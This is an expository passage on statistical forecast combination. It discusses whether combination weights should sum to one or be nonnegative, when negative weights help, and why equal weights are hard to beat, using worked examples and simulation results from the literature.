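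The exact figures for heavy-tailed predictors are not reliable, however. A t distribution with two degrees of freedom has infinite variance, so the expected squared forecast error is infinite unless the combination estimates every coefficient exactly. A few extreme test observations can therefore dominate the averages. Zou and colleagues also appear to have simulated only one data set for each setting, since every reported share of zero weights corresponds to a whole number of candidates. With normal predictors, the differences between the box and the simplex are too large for this to matter much, but some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

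### Comparisons that change the signs too

In his 2008 article, Hansen compared 11 forecasting methods on simulated samples of 200 observations. The candidate models were 13 nested regressions with zero to 12 predictors or, when the outcomes came from a moving-average process, 13 autoregressions with zero to 12 lags. He varied the pattern of the coefficients and how predictable the outcome was, and averaged the squared forecast errors over 20,000 samples.

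In each setting, a method's regret is its expected squared error minus that of the best of the 11 methods. The table shows the largest regret over all the settings for each of four methods, as a percentage of σ².

| Method | Regressions | Autoregressions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0 | 50.0 |
| Granger–Ramanathan, free weights | 18.6 | 15.6 |
| Granger–Ramanathan, simplex weights | 2.0 | 1.7 |
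| Mallows, simplex weights | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Mallows averaging had the lowest maximum regret of all 11 methods, although others beat it in some settings. Restricting the Granger–Ramanathan weights to the simplex greatly reduced their maximum regret, but this requires the weights both to sum to one and to be nonnegative. The sum constraint removes only one of the 13 weights to be estimated, so the ban on negative weights probably accounts for most of the improvement. The nested forecasts are also very similar, which makes large weights of opposite signs likely when negative weights are allowed. The two simplex methods differ only in their criterion, and Hansen gave no figures for unrestricted Mallows weights.

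Equal weights did badly because the candidate regressions include some predictors much more often than others. The first predictor is in 12 of the 13 regressions and the last is in only one, so equal weights multiply their estimated effects by about 12/13 and 1/13. This loses a lot of signal when the later predictors matter.

In his 1996 work on stacked regressions, Breiman combined regression trees of different sizes. In a simulation, he also combined linear regressions on subsets of the predictors and ridge regressions. He chose the weights to minimise the squared errors of cross-validated predictions. The weights had to be non-negative but did not have to sum to one. According to Ting and Witten (1999), forbidding negative weights was crucial to guaranteeing that the combination was more accurate than the best single predictor.

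That result doesn't isolate the effect of requiring the weights to sum to one, but it shows that stacking can work without that rule. The rule may matter little when every candidate predicts the whole outcome, because a regression without an intercept then gives weights that sum to close to one anyway, as in the earlier example with forecasts near 10.

### When negative weights help

Banning negative weights can also discard useful information. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, studied this question for unbiased forecasts whose weights sum to one. With two forecasts, let σ_1 and σ_2 be the standard deviations of their errors and ρ the correlation between the errors. The best weight on the first is

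w_1 = (σ_2² − ρσ_1σ_2) / (σ_1² + σ_2² − 2ρσ_1σ_2).

This is negative when ρ is greater than σ_2/σ_1, which requires the first forecast to be less accurate than the second and closely related to it.

In the earlier example with error variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 1.6, the better forecast has a standard deviation of 1, the worse one has a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation is 0.8. Since 0.8 is above ½, the worse forecast gets a negative weight, −1/3. Suppose the better forecast is 102 and the worse one is 105. The combination is

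(4/3) × 102 − (1/3) × 105 = 101.

The two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction, and the worse one usually misses by more. Here the worse forecast is the higher one, which suggests that both are too high. Simplex weights cannot give 101, because it is below both forecasts.

For more than two forecasts, Radchenko and colleagues derived a condition under which a forecast's best weight is negative. The condition holds whenever the coefficients from a regression of that forecast's errors on those of the others would sum to more than one. This can happen even if no single correlation is high. For example, suppose all the error variances are equal and one forecast's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of each of four others, whose errors are uncorrelated with each other. The coefficients then sum to 1.2, and the first forecast's best weight is about −0.08.

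The weights are hard to estimate when two forecasts are very similar. If the correlation is 0.95 and the first forecast's standard deviation is 1.1 times the second's, the best weight on the first is −0.375. If the second's standard deviation is 1.1 times the first's, the best weight on the first is 1.375. A small error in estimating the variances can therefore change the weights greatly.

Setting negative weights to zero reduces this variation, but Radchenko and colleagues argued that zero is an arbitrary limit. They let the data choose the lower limit, which could be negative. For forecasts from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, they reported that this could reduce error relative to equal weights by more than 10 per cent for inflation, up to 20 per cent for economic growth and more than 20 per cent for unemployment. Allowing even slightly negative weights sometimes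 improved forecasts by more than 10 per cent. These results are evidence that a ban on negative weights can be too strict, but they don't show that the weights should sum to anything other than one.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights did badly in Hansen's simulations, but Elliott observed that they often beat estimated weights in practice. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation that takes into account that the weights are estimated.

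Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.2 and a covariance of 0.8. The best sum-to-one weights are (⅔, ⅓), with an error variance of 0.933. Equal weights have an error variance of 0.95, only 0.017 higher. Estimating one weight by regression from T months of past forecasts adds about 0.933/T to the expected squared error. The estimated weights therefore beat equal weights only with more than about 56 months of data. If the forecasts are quarterly, the threshold is 56 quarters, or 14 years.

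The number of forecasts matters as well. If v is the error variance of the best combination, the approximate costs of estimating M weights are

- (M − 1)v/T for sum-to-one weights,
- Mv/T for free weights.

With ten forecasts and 40 quarters, estimation adds about 22.5 per cent to the squared error of sum-to-one weights and 25 per cent to that of free weights. Most of the added error comes from estimating the weights instead of using equal ones, and dropping the sum-to-one rule adds relatively little. The success of equal weights is therefore a good reason to avoid estimating many separate weights, but it is weak evidence that the weights should sum to exactly one.

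A forecaster could keep the weights equal and estimate only their total, by multiplying the simple average by a number s. Suppose the outcome is a deviation from its long-run average, the square of its true mean averages 4, and the simple average of the forecasts adds independent noise with variance 1. The best s is then 4/5 = 0.8, which lowers the expected squared error by 0.2. If σ² = 1, estimating s from 40 quarters adds only about 0.045 to that error, so it is still lower than when the weights must sum to one. If the forecasters each know about different influences on the outcome, the best s can be above 1, as with regressions on separate groups of predictors.

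Comparing this scaled average with the simple average would isolate the effect of requiring the weights to sum to one, and would require estimating only one number. That effect is not isolated when equal weights are compared with estimated weights, because the two also differ in how they divide the total among the forecasts.

### The missing comparison on real data

No real-data comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to change only whether the weights must sum to one, although such a comparison may exist outside the model-averaging literature. Zou and colleagues used only simulated data. Elliott and Liao's 2025 study used real forecasts of economic growth, but it compared estimated weights with equal ones. Zhu and Zou's comparison on wage data added a ridge penalty when it removed the constraints.

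Older evidence from real forecasts, such as Granger and Ramanathan's for hog prices and Clemen's for gross national product, is mixed. Comparing box and simplex weights on later outcomes, with the same candidates and criterion, would be more informative.

### Choosing a constraint

Zou and colleagues suggested two ways to choose a constraint for a particular problem. The first uses the forecaster's prior beliefs about the weights. A Bayesian forecaster can express these beliefs as a probability distribution and choose the weights that are most probable given the data. With a uniform distribution over the box or the simplex, this gives the least-squares weights in that set. A normal distribution gives free weights with a penalty on their squares, much like Zhu and Zou's ridge penalty.

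A uniform distribution over the box may not match what the forecaster believes about the sum of the weights. With ten candidate models, the expected sum is 5, and the probability of a sum below one is about 1 in 3.6 million. A uniform distribution is therefore not neutral about whether the weights sum to one, although this does not change which weights within the box are most probable.

Their second procedure uses data:

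1. Randomly divide the observations into three equal parts and fit the candidates to the first.
2. For each constraint, choose the weights that minimise squared error on the second part.
3. Find the absolute forecast errors on the third part, and record the size that a chosen share of them, such as 90 per cent, does not exceed.
4. Choose the constraint for which this size is smallest.

The size recorded in step 3 is half the width of a prediction interval. Constructing such intervals from errors on separate data is called conformal inference. Zou and colleagues did not test the procedure in their simulations.

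The constraint with the narrowest interval need not have the lowest squared error. Suppose that, on ten test observations, one constraint gives nine errors of size 1 and one of size 10, while another gives ten errors of size 2. For an 80 per cent interval, the procedure compares the ninth smallest errors and selects the first constraint, even though its mean squared error is 10.9 and the second's is 4. With only 48 months of data, each part has 16 months, and the choice for a 90 per cent interval depends on each constraint's largest error in the third part.

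A forecaster who cares about squared error can compare mean squared errors in step 3 instead. With time series, the third part should contain the most recent observations, because a random split would test some forecasts on months earlier than the data used to fit the models.

Small differences in forecast error remain hard to detect. Suppose σ = 1 and the forecasts under two constraints typically differ by 0.2. If one of them always equals the true mean, its expected squared error is lower by 0.2² = 0.04. The difference between their average squared errors over T test months has a standard error of about 2 × 0.2/√T, which is 0.1 for 16 months. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error at about 400 months.
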